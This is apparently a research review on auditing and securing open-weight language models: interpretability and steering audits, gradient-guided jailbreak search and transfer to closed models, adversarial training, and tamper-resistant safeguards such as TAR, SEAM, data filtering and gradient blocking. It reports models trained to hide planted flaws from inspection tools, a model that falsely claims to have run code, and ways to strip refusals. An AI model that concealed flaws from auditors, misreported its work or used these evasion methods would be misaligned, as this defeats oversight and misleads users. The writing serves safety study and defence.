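They offer an explanation for the contrast with planted flaws. A planted flaw often shows up as a concept unrelated to the prompt, such as a secret word that is active although nobody has mentioned it, so an investigator can find it by looking for whatever is out of place. A natural behaviour usually has its cause in the prompt itself. The tools nearly always picked up both the cause and the behaviour, here the input names and the wrong range, but not the connection between them. The plain-language descriptions stated this causal connection in only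 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

The test covers only behaviours that someone could explain by editing the prompt, and for those an auditor doesn't need to read activations. Interpretability tools matter most where no such check exists, for instance when a developer wants to know whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. The tools' failure on the easier questions is a reason for caution about trusting them on the harder ones. Karvonen and colleagues also let the tools read activations but not change them, because changing them would have been too close to running the experiment.

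### Changing the model to test it

An auditor who has the weights isn't restricted to reading. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, used steering to look for bias in models that make simulated decisions about loans, university admissions, medical questions and criminal trials. The usual black-box test changes a detail such as an applicant's gender and compares the decisions. Cyberey and colleagues removed that detail from the text and varied the model's internal representation of gender or race instead. They used a refined version of the difference between averages:

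h′ = h − (the part of h that lies along v) + λv

Subtracting the existing part puts every case at the same neutral starting point. The researchers then moved λ from −1 to 1 in small steps, recorded the decisions, and fitted a straight line. The slope of that line measures how strongly the decision depends on the concept. If the probability of a bad credit rating rises from 40% at λ = −1 to 44% at λ = 1, the slope is 2 percentage points per unit of λ.

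On the loan task, changing the stated gender shifted Llama 3.1 8B's ratings by less than 1 point, which looks fair. Steering its representation of gender gave a slope of about 5 points, with worse ratings for men. The largest discrepancy came from Saul-7B, a model specialised in legal texts, which had to convict or acquit a defendant based on a single remark. It convicted speakers of African American dialect only about 3 points more often than speakers of mainstream English. Steering its representation of race gave a slope of about 20 points, with more convictions towards the Black end.

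It isn't clear that the steering figures are accurate. When Cyberey and colleagues stated the defendant's race outright, Saul-7B convicted white defendants almost 15 points more often. A black-box test could therefore also reveal a large effect, but in the opposite direction. A second steering vector, made from different texts, pointed the same way as the first but gave a slope of under 5 points instead of 20. A pattern that separates two groups of texts may include formality or tone as well as race, and steering changes all of these together.

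The loan task provides better support for steering. When the researchers added stronger indirect hints of gender to the applications, the black-box measurements moved closer to the steering results. The steering results had therefore correctly indicated that the first black-box test was too weak. Auditors could use steering in other tasks to decide which black-box tests to run, then rely on those tests to measure the size of the bias.

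Two other methods change the weights so that a model reveals more about itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B with different planted behaviours. They trained a single low-rank update that caused each copy to describe its behaviour when asked. The investigator succeeded 59% of the time when the update was added to the AuditBench models, which were not used to train it. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads activations. However, Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for batched text completion, so the lead may be as small as one point.

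The update also drew out 16 of the 52 behaviours planted in a public reconstruction of the model from Marks and colleagues' auditing game, compared with 2 without it, but the model never stated the objective that connected them. The method is weaker on behaviours that were already in the base model when the researchers trained the update. In a test of two such behaviours, the model described them in 8 to 10% of its answers, compared with 22 to 26% when someone had planted them afterwards. The lower figures apply to a developer worried about its own original model.

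Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, address a problem that spoiled the sandbagging contest, where harmless models also improved after training and so looked guilty. They train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but allow only a small share of the adjustable numbers to change. A model that already has the behaviour should need little adjustment to show it everywhere, while one that has to learn it from nothing should need more. They measure this with a ratio:

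R = (score after adjusting a fraction of the numbers) / (score after adjusting all of them)

Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran, although ordinary test prompts don't reveal this. With 5% of the numbers free to change, the ratio R was 0.64 for that behaviour. It was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, and an extensive search had found neither in the model. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the unmodified model they came from. An auditor doesn't need to know what triggers a behaviour, but has to suspect that behaviour already and needs other models or behaviours for comparison to interpret R. Kane and colleagues haven't yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

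They suggest that a provider could adapt its fine-tuning service for such tests, but these services are also becoming less available. OpenAI closed self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and its remaining customers won't be able to start new training from 6 January 2027.

### What better tools would change

Research on how models represent refusal internally, including work by Arditi and colleagues in 2024, made refusal easy to remove. An attacker can remove it without understanding the rest of the model, and can check immediately whether the edit worked by asking a question that the original model refused.

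A researcher who inspects a model usually has no such check, and finding a suspicious pattern doesn't establish that it affects the model's behaviour. At present, attackers can use access to activations to get a dependable result, while researchers get clues of uneven quality, which have helped most with flaws that other researchers planted.

Better tools would add little for an attacker who only wants to remove refusal, but researchers have far more to gain from them. With a tool that reliably traced behaviours to their causes, the developer of an open or a closed model could identify which part of the training to correct. Such a tool might also provide evidence that a model doesn't have a particular failure, which black-box testing can't provide.

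Publishing inspection methods could also help some attackers. Someone who wanted to distribute a model with a concealed flaw could run the best inspection tools on it first and keep training it until the tools no longer detected the flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues did something similar when they trained their models not to confess, and the stronger version of that training defeated most of their inspection tools.

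As with fine-tuning, researchers can develop their methods on older models. AuditBench and the introspection update both relied mainly on Llama 3.3 70B. But using a finished tool to check a particular model for natural flaws requires access to that model, because these flaws vary from one model to the next. Gemma 3 27B, for example, tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, while comparable Qwen and OLMo models don't. An auditor can get the necessary access only if the developer has published the model's weights or given the auditor permission to examine it.

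## Experiments with gradient-guided search for failures

An auditor who finds a suspicious pattern in a model's activations still has to find the inputs that make the model misbehave. If she has the weights, she can use gradients to search for these inputs. Attackers can run the same search, and some of the inputs they find also work on closed models whose weights they don't have.

### From blind trial to directed search

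The toy model with three weights computes its score for opening a reply with "Sorry" as

s = 1.5 × (0.5x₁ + x₂)

Without the weights, someone trying to lower the score would have to change each input separately and run the model each time to see the effect. The gradient gives both effects at once. The score falls by 0.75 when x₁ falls by 1 and by 1.5 when x₂ falls by 1, so x₂ is the better input to change.

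Using gradients saves very little computation when there are only two inputs to adjust. But a prompt of 50 text fragments, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, has about five million variants that differ by a single fragment. Without gradients, a searcher would have to run the model on all of them to find the best. One gradient calculation ranks them all, so the searcher can run the model on only the most promising. The ranking is only approximate, because replacing one fragment with another is never a tiny change.

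To compute a gradient, a program works backwards from the output through every layer, using each layer's weights and activations. Users of a hosted service can't do this because the service returns only text, sometimes with probabilities. They can estimate the gradient by sending many slightly different prompts and comparing the replies, but *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) points out that this is an inefficient way to get what someone with the weights can compute directly. It also leaves the provider with a record of many odd requests.

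Casper and colleagues add that gradient-guided and black-box searches find different failures. People who write prompts by hand, and many black-box programs, find prompts that cause failures and read like natural language. Gradient-guided search often finds prompts that look like gibberish, which nobody would think to type. An auditor who uses only black-box methods will probably miss the failures those prompts cause.

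### Training a model on its own failures

An ordinary test measures how a model handles typical prompts, whereas a worst-case test measures how it handles the most damaging prompt that a search can find. Adversarial training uses those damaging prompts as training examples. The trainer looks for the weights θ that make this quantity as small as possible:

average over prompts x of [ the largest value of L(x + d, θ) over all allowed changes d ]

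Here L is a number that rises as the model's reply gets worse. The search finds the change d that raises L most, and the trainer adjusts the weights to lower L. The search then starts over, because the adjusted model has different weaknesses.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured the effect of adversarial training mainly on classifiers, models that sort text into groups such as spam and legitimate email. On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the success rate of attacks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. On the spam task, adversarial training that used 0.001% as much computing as the model's original training cut one attack's success rate from 50% to below 10%. But when the researchers moved the attacking text from the end of the input to the beginning, no model of any size reliably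 resisted it.

They also compared what each side has to spend. Suppose the cost of an attack that succeeds 2% of the time grows with the defender's spending D as

attack cost ∝ Dᵏ

The defender keeps pace only if k is at least 1, and k was below 1 for every model size in the comparison. If k were 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much compute would only double the compute an attacker needs. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so the defender might eventually win if that trend continues. But the comparison overstates the defender's position for open-weight models, because the defender can't spend any more on a copy once it has been downloaded, while attackers can keep buying compute for years.

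### Training against disturbed activations

Searching through text is slow, and the trainer has to repeat the search in every round. Many researchers therefore change numbers inside the model instead of the words, either the numbers that represent each text fragment or the activations in later layers. These numbers can vary smoothly, so the gradient leads more directly to a damaging change. The change needn't correspond to anything a person could type, which is why Casper and colleagues expect this method to expose failures that are hard to reach through text. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) found that well-trained models remain fragile under such changes, and that further training on the most fragile layers made the models more robust without harming their general performance.

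In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of adversarial training on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They attacked each version on 100 harmful requests using five methods, including gradient-guided search and a method in which a second language model writes natural-sounding prompts. The last column of the table covers harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and higher figures in that column are better.

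| Extra training | Gradient-guided attack succeeds | Natural-sounding prompts succeed | At least one of five attacks succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| Against disturbed input numbers | 4% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| Against disturbed activations | 9% | 94% | 94% | 44% |
| Against disturbed input numbers and attack text | 4% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
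| Hu and colleagues' method | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

The older kinds of training nearly stopped the gradient-guided attack, but most requests still got through by other routes, and the models refused more harmless questions. Hu and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of weakness. Model-specific weaknesses are quirks of one set of weights, and gradient-guided search mostly finds these. Data-specific weaknesses come from the text that all models learn from, in which some ordinary phrasings tend to precede harmful answers. Training on altered versions of a fixed list of prompts protects the model against prompts close to those on the list, but the model can still fail when someone puts the same request in the past tense or in another language.

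The paper's own method adds 1,600 natural-sounding prompts to the training and disturbs those as well. On Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion weights, at least one attack succeeded on 18% of requests, compared with 75% to 93% for earlier methods. Both parts were necessary, since training Llama 3 on the new prompts without disturbing them left 88% of requests open to some attack. The method probably works less well than these results suggest, because the natural-sounding prompts in the test came from the same technique as those in the training. The share of harmless requests that Qwen answered also fell from 75% to 46%.

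Other researchers are improving how training uses disturbances. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and Ebrahimi, 2026) gives more weight to the examples that a model handles worst, and reports significantly fewer successful attacks. This reweights prompts already in the training set, so it may not help much with phrasings the set lacks. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the resources that training needs, but the method has been tested only on classifiers.

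### Attacking a model one already holds

Gradients add little for an attacker who has a model's weights and wants that model to comply. On the original Llama 3, the gradient-guided attack succeeded on 39 of the 100 requests, while a black-box method that tries many variations of a request succeeded on 99. Changing the weights is even more dependable, as Che and colleagues showed when they compared weight tampering with text attacks, and the modified model keeps complying without a new search for each request. Gradient-guided search gives the attacker something new only if it finds inputs that also work on someone else's model.

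### Why text can work on a second model

In 2023, Zou and colleagues used gradients on open models to find text that also got harmful answers out of ChatGPT, Claude and other closed models. When an attack developed on one model also works on another, this is known as transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) puts the increase in harmful answers at around 24% for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2.

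Gupta and colleagues also explain why adversarial text can transfer between models when disturbances of the activations usually don't. Models that learn from similar data respond to inputs in similar ways, but they may arrange the information differently inside. Suppose model A has activations (2, 1) for some request and computes a refusal score of 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. Model B has the same activations in the opposite order, (1, 2), and computes −1 × 1 + 3 × 2, which is also 5. Any change to the text alters both scores equally, but subtracting 1 from the first activation lowers A's score to 2 and raises B's to 6.

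Their experiments fit this account. Disturbances of activations optimised on one language model were overwhelmingly ineffective on others. Text found on pairs of image-reading models worked on other such models from 0 to 100% of the time. Images transfer poorly, perhaps because they reach the language part of such a model much as a disturbance of its activations would. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) had reported little or no transfer for images found by gradient search.

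Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tried 10,329 attack prompts on 20 open models and measured how similarly each pair of models represented harmless questions. A prompt was most likely to transfer from one model to another if it worked well on the first and the two models were similar. The researchers also trained one open model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions, after which prompts found on the imitating model worked better on the model it imitated. A provider that watches only for harmful requests might not notice an attacker preparing in this way. All the target models were open, so the danger to closed models is an inference.

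### Recent success rates on closed models

Text found by gradient-guided search on one developer's model now transfers poorly to other developers' models. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) took prompts that had succeeded on the open model Qwen3 8B and tried them on OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Prompts from a standard gradient-guided search succeeded 2.0% of the time on o4-mini and 2.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 64.0% and 71.3% for the best of six other search methods.

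*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found a similar pattern for the hidden instructions used in prompt injection. Text found by gradient search that had worked on Qwen3 4B succeeded about 25% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models. It largely failed on models from other developers. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, with a success rate of 1.9% to 7.7%.

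In November 2026, *JailBound* reported that prompts fitted to Qwen 2.5 14B transferred to a wide range of models. The average success rate was 56.5% on the 32-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 and 24.0% on one of the Llama models. Rates on Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems were in the lowest range, and Gemini's was in between. The results suggest that prompts fitted too closely to the first model transfer less well, which agrees with Hu and colleagues' view that gradient-guided search mostly finds quirks of one set of weights.

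An attacker may therefore benefit more from testing prompts on an open model than from using its gradients. He can try thousands of prompts on his own copy, where no provider sees the failures, and send only the successful ones to a closed service. An 8-billion-weight model from 2025 was enough to produce the 64% and 71% success rates, so a new and stronger release may add little to this ability. The closed models tested also date from 2025, and the rates may not hold for the newest ones. Angell and colleagues warn that weak grading often counts harmless replies as successes, so high transfer rates can overstate what an attacker obtains.

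The difference between model families could matter a lot to companies that publish some models and keep others closed. OpenAI trained both gpt-oss-120b and its closed models, and Google trained both the open Gemma and the closed Gemini. If each company's open and closed models resemble each other as much as the Qwen models do, its open release would be the best place to search for inputs that cause failures in its closed models. The recent tests all started from Qwen models, so they don't show whether OpenAI's or Google's models are this similar.

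### Whether a closed provider can find the weakness first

Defenders of open weights can reply that the provider of a closed model can search the same open models and fix a weakness before attackers exploit it. The provider can also search its own model directly because it has the weights, so it needs open models mainly to learn which weaknesses outsiders are likely to find.

Even a small change to a closed model may defeat inputs that attackers have already found. *Snare* (2026) reports that text found by gradient search on several open models almost never worked on the same models after a defensive low-rank update. If a developer publishes the updated weights, attackers can run the search again, which they can't do on a closed model. However, the update was designed to frustrate this kind of attack, so ordinary retraining may protect less.

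A provider can also add filters. Angell and colleagues prefer filters to further safety training because a provider can inspect and upgrade a filter without changing the model. Filters are usually classifiers, so Howe and colleagues' results suggest that adversarial training would make them considerably harder to beat, though not impossible. Keeping filters private may also help, since Zingg and colleagues cite some evidence that attacks succeed more often when attackers have access to a model's guardrails.

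Nobody appears to have published figures on how long providers take to fix a weakness after someone finds it on an open model, or on how many of the known inputs still work after the fix. The drop from around 24% in 2023 to 2% or 3% in 2026 might mean that providers now block most text found by gradient search, but the tests used different open models and different measures, and newer models may resist gibberish for other reasons.

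Further evidence suggests that the repairs are incomplete. Training that nearly stopped gradient-guided attacks on Llama 3 left it open to natural-sounding prompts, and some prompts found on Qwen3 8B worked on o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash most of the time. Providers seem much better at stopping prompts that look like gibberish than ones that read like ordinary requests.

### Who gains more from gradients

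For the open model itself, gradients help researchers more than attackers, because attackers can change the weights instead. Researchers have no good substitute for gradients in worst-case testing and adversarial training. This testing and training benefits people who use the model as intended, such as a company whose email assistant has to resist prompt injection.

For closed models, whether attackers or researchers and providers gain more depends on how closely the closed model resembles the open one. When the two come from different developers, researchers and providers probably gain more, because gradients seem to add only a few percentage points to an attacker's success rate and the provider can harden its model with methods that researchers developed on open ones. When a developer releases an open model that is closely related to its closed one, attackers may gain more, at least until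 the developer fixes the failures that a search of the open model reveals. The developer has both sets of weights before the release, so it can run that search and test the results on its closed model before anyone else can.

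## Tests of safeguards designed to survive modification

A developer can fix some of an open model's failures before release, but anyone who downloads the weights can still undo its safeguards. Some researchers are therefore trying to build safeguards that survive modification. If they succeeded, attackers would lose most of what they gain from a release, because dangerous abilities would be missing or too hard to unlock. Safety researchers could still read activations, compute gradients and fine-tune the model for other purposes.

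A durable safeguard would also avoid the patching problem if the model had it from the start, because the developer would never have published an unprotected version for attackers to go back to. Attackers could still switch to another open-weight model of similar ability that lacks the safeguard, so one careful developer can't achieve much alone.

In their review of open technical problems, Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so designers can only hope to make removal burdensome. Researchers often measure durability in steps of hostile fine-tuning. Papers introducing a defence often report that it withstood thousands or more harmful training examples. When other researchers test such defences, the best hold for only several hundred steps.

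### Training a model to resist retraining

In ordinary safety training, the trainer checks how the model responds as it stands. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues proposed in 2024, has the trainer check how it responds after an attack. In each round, the trainer simulates a few steps of harmful fine-tuning and measures how strongly the resulting model prefers a harmful answer to a refusal. The trainer then adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated attack does less damage. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, give an objective that amounts to making this quantity as small as possible:

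average over simulated attacks a of [ H(a(θ)) ] + λR(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights before the attack and a(θ) for the weights after it. H is high when the attacked model favors harmful answers. R rises when the model gets worse at predicting harmless text, or when its activations on that text drift from the original model's. A larger λ puts more emphasis on keeping the model useful.

In the toy model with three weights, the score for opening with "Sorry" was 3, which gave a refusal probability of 88%. Suppose a simulated attack lowers that score by 2. The probability falls to 50%, and TAR penalises the model for the 50%, although it looked safe before the attack. If training raises the initial score to 5, the same attack leaves it at 3 and the model still refuses 88% of the time. But an attack twice as long brings the score down to 1, and the probability is 50% again. (Real training needn't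 just raise the score. It can also move the weights to a region where each step of an attack achieves less.)

TAR's protection therefore depends on how closely real attacks resemble the simulated ones. Kuo and colleagues trained TAR versions of models with 1 to 8 billion weights, using simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps. Longer simulations would require more computation in every round of training. Casper and colleagues add that models with this type of defence are trained against a narrow class of attacks, and suggest that a more varied set might give broader protection.

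TAR also makes models less useful. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studied a different safeguard and did not compare it with TAR, because TAR required a lot of computation and was delicate. The paper cites two earlier evaluations, one by Che and colleagues, in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and less capable at unrelated tasks. Kuo and colleagues' results also suggest that TAR is delicate. On one of three standard tests, their TAR version of Llama 3.1 8B complied with 29% of harmful requests before any attack, compared with 7% for the model they started from.

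A related defence, SEAM, lets an attacker retrain the model but aims to ruin it in the process. The trainer compares the gradient for harmful text with the gradient for ordinary text and pushes the two in opposite directions. The measure is their cosine similarity:

similarity = (g₁·g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

The bars stand for the length of a list of numbers. The similarity is 1 when two gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Near −1, every adjustment that makes the model better at harmful answers makes it worse at ordinary ones, so an attacker should end up with a model that complies with harmful requests but can't do much.

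In tests published in May 2026, Kuo and colleagues found both TAR and SEAM weak against simple, well-known attacks, though TAR held up better. They explain that such defences assume an attacker must teach the model something harmful, but much of that knowledge is already in the model and the defences only suppress it. When they included one of the simple attacks in the defence's training, attack success rates fell by only 10% to 20%.

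### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

If safeguards fail because hazardous knowledge remains in the model, a developer can try to keep that knowledge out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025 by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, is the most thorough public test of this idea. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion fragments of text. They trained one model on all the data and others on data without documents on hazardous biology.

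The filter first searched every document for terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 texts on sensitive biology. About 91% of documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and went straight into the training data. The stricter version of the filter discarded all the flagged documents. In the milder version, the researchers used a small classifier during the final phase of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless, which cut the share discarded in that phase from 9.36% to 4.96%. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing that training required.

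Measuring what a model doesn't know was difficult because always choosing the longest answer on the standard four-option test scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately, without seeing the other options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

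They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million fragments of biology text, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. One of those safeguards, representation rerouting, was the most successful unlearning method in Che and colleagues' experiments, but it quickly failed even under fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text. The same fine-tuning did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is therefore unlikely to restore that knowledge by accident.

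O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much. Anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost, and Casper and colleagues put the price of such an attack at perhaps tens of dollars. A shortage of good material may stop an attacker, who has to supply the knowledge that a filtered model lacks rather than just revive it. The biology texts and related test materials that O'Brien and colleagues used cost their creators more than $200,000, and they were fairly harmless stand-ins. Dangerous texts would probably be harder to assemble, but nobody has measured how much of them an attacker would need.

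The models were also small, handled only text, had no training as chat assistants, and were weaker than other open models of their size. Multiple-choice questions about harmless stand-ins may not predict how a model would perform in a real attempt to make a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues expect that other attacks would recover more than theirs did. One of their attacks, which altered activations, worked surprisingly well when the model could compare the answer options but failed when the options were hidden, so the model may have learned to answer multiple-choice questions better without learning more biology.

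Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied with the question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote a thousand questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. Adding representation rerouting to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper can also read it without a model's help, so the model may add little. But human experts search for technical answers better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models. If so, a model that lacks the relevant knowledge would be at a disadvantage even with a search tool, but they knew of no direct test in large models.

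O'Brien and colleagues also tried training models on false information about dangerous biology. This training gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because the invented documents made them familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Despite these gaps, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call filtering one of the most durable defences available. The framework, published in November, was written jointly by Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. However, a developer has to decide on the filter before initial training starts, and may discover only at the end of a long and expensive run that the filter missed something.

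### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Filtering training data seems to work for facts but much less well for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed, and these didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that insulting someone or agreeing to a bad request takes no precise knowledge, so a model can learn to do it from almost any text. By contrast, scientific facts are precise, and a model learns them from a small number of documents.

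According to Casper and colleagues, filters that cover an entire field of science have produced durable safeguards, but filters for narrower topics within a field have not. They also cite Wallace and colleagues, who found one form of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Developers rarely say how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell why some filters work and others fail.

Texts about enhancing viruses use specialist terms that rarely appear in unrelated texts. The researchers could therefore use a simple word list to find candidates for removal, and could discard all of them, along with a good deal of harmless biology, without visibly damaging the model's other abilities.

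Such a line is harder to draw around hacking. Suppose a program reserves space for 100 characters but accepts 150. Programmers and attackers both need to recognise this mistake, whether to fix it or to exploit it. A model can learn to recognise it from textbooks, bug reports and records of past repairs, which also make the model good at programming. Removing this material would make the model much less valuable to customers. If the developer removes only texts that openly discuss attacks, the model can probably infer much of the missing information from the remaining material. Casper and colleagues list offensive and defensive security among the abilities for which the usefulness of filtering is an open question.

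Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly for general reasons, such as poor time management. This also suggests that hacking ability may depend largely on being a competent programmer who doesn't give up. If so, there is no separate body of text to leave out of the training data. In the title of its August 2026 announcement, which Tse and colleagues cite, Z.AI described GLM-5.3 as a coding model with "emergent cyber capabilities".

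This limitation matters less than it might, because filtering works best against the kind of misuse that defences outside the model are slowest to counter. Protection against cyberattacks still depends largely on those outside defences, and so on how well people maintain them.

### Publishing most of a model and protecting the rest

*Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, August 2026) proposes that a developer leave most weights open to retraining but protect a small component that blocks training on harmful examples.

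The component sits after the model's last layer. It multiplies each list of activations h by a number that it computes using a fixed grid W, and a second component then reverses the multiplication, so the model's answers stay the same. During training, gradients have to travel backwards through the component, where every term includes h multiplied by W. The researchers choose W so that this product is close to zero for a collection of harmful examples. Those examples then send almost no gradient to the earlier layers, and the model can't learn from them. In practice, the component blocks the gradient completely whenever this ratio is at or below a threshold:

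r = ‖hW‖ / ‖h‖

Suppose there are only two activations, and W sets the first to zero and keeps the second. For a harmful example with h = (2, 0.1), W changes h to (0, 0.1), so r is about 0.05. For a harmless example with h = (1, 3), W changes h to (0, 3), so r is about 0.95. With a threshold of 0.1, only the harmless example can train the model.

Huang and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B with three sets of harmful examples. The original models complied with at most 7% of harmful requests. After fine-tuning on about a hundred harmful examples, compliance rose to between 21.5% and 78% in the unprotected models and didn't change in the protected ones.

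The conditions strongly favoured the defence. For two of the three sets, the attack used the same hundred examples that the researchers had used to build the component. For the third, the researchers had chosen the threshold using the attacker's kind of data. An attacker with different examples might get past the defence. Huang and colleagues warn that harmful examples that escape blocking gradually distort the structure the defence relies on.

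Their threat model also excludes any attack that deletes, bypasses, replaces or separately retrains the protected component. They assume that the developer can make the component hard to remove, for instance by encrypting it or merging it with neighbouring parts of the model, but they discuss this mainly in theory. They limit the attacker to ordinary fine-tuning with little computing power, such as one graphics processor, so the results provide little evidence about methods that edit weights without training. In a normal release, the attacker has the complete file and can remove a layer, so the whole defence depends on the developer making removal difficult, which nobody has yet tested.

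Stronger safeguards tend to make the model less open. Casper and colleagues discuss models that run only on approved hardware, or only on inputs that the developer has encrypted. They note that existing encryption systems can handle only tens of millions of weights, a tiny fraction of a modern language model. A developer can also keep a few layers on its own server, but attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part, and the user's computer and the server must exchange data for every fragment of text. People can't run any of these models independently, so Casper and colleagues see them as possible stages on the way to an open release.

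Tse and colleagues mention another approach, in which the developer trains selected abilities into separate modules and leaves the hazardous modules out of the release. If the separation were complete, the published file would contain no hazardous abilities for an attacker to recover. Researchers have so far demonstrated this only at small scale.

### What the safeguards cost researchers

A defence against retraining affects safety researchers as well as attackers. Evaluators need to fine-tune a model on harmful material to measure the worst a modified version could do, and researchers need to do the same to plant harmful flaws for auditing games. If SEAM protects the model, this fine-tuning should damage its general ability, and the researcher would then have trouble separating the effect under study from the damage.

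In Huang and colleagues' hardest tests, the protected component also blocked 21% of harmless training examples for Qwen and 31% for Llama. A researcher who fine-tuned either model might not notice losing these examples, which would tend to be the ones most like harmful text. Safety researchers have particular reason to use such examples. Because the component stops gradients before they reach the earlier layers, it would presumably also interfere with gradient-guided search and with adversarial training on harmful requests.

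These defences can also make a model look safer than it is, because they may block the method an evaluator uses to restore a dangerous ability but not another method. Tse and colleagues warn that the methods for evaluating such defences can lead reviewers to overestimate their durability. They recommend that developers report the remaining risk of an open model with wider uncertainty than for a closed one.

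Filtering interferes much less with the experiment. A filtered model's gradients and activations work normally, and a researcher can fine-tune it on anything. Researchers could have used filtered models just as well to plant two of the behaviours in AuditBench's models, flattery and scepticism about AI regulation, because neither depends on knowledge of pathogens.

Researchers can't use a filtered model to study the knowledge it lacks, for example to test whether an unlearning method erases hazardous biology or to find out how a model represents that biology internally. For this they need an unfiltered model, which may be an older or weaker one. O'Brien and colleagues published filtered and unfiltered models with the same design and amount of training, so that others can compare a model that never learned something with one that only suppresses it. They withheld the documents they had filtered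 out. Biologists who want help with legitimate work on dangerous pathogens would lose more than safety researchers, since the filter removes the knowledge these biologists need.

### How many developers publish tampering tests

Few developers have disclosed whether their open models resist tampering. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports of ten widely downloaded families of language models released between January and October 2025, each from a different organisation. Only OpenAI reported tampering tests, for gpt-oss. The other nine reports, including those for Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek's R1 and Google's Gemma 3, didn't mention any. None of the ten described training the model to resist tampering.

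Six of the ten reported selecting training data for safety, in passages ranging from a sentence or two for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 to a full section for IBM's Granite 3.3. Some of those passages concern data for later safety training, which doesn't keep knowledge out of the model in the first place. None of the image and video models in the survey had published tampering tests, although Casper and colleagues chose them because people commonly use them to make deepfakes.

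Casper and colleagues stress that a developer may have run tests without mentioning them. They also see little commercial incentive to develop strong safeguards for open models. Z.AI's GLM-4.5 was one of the models without published tampering tests. In the November 2026 framework, Z.AI and Concordia AI say that developers must test a model's worst-case ability under hostile fine-tuning before releasing its weights.

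## What attackers and defenders have done with released weights

Few developers publish models whose safeguards survive modification, so people who want an open-weight model without refusals can usually make one or download a copy that someone else has modified. Thousands of these copies are available, which shows that people outside laboratories are removing refusals, as the experiments showed they could. It is much harder to find out who uses the copies and whether they do any harm with them.

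### Counting models that no longer refuse

In May 2026 Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models whose makers had edited the weights to remove refusals, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the American public broadcaster NPR. A counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska told NPR that these models outnumber those on the site that lost their refusals in other ways. Free software now automates the editing, which builds on research into how models represent refusal internally. Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice tests AI models for safety, said that the job used to need a senior data scientist but that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it.

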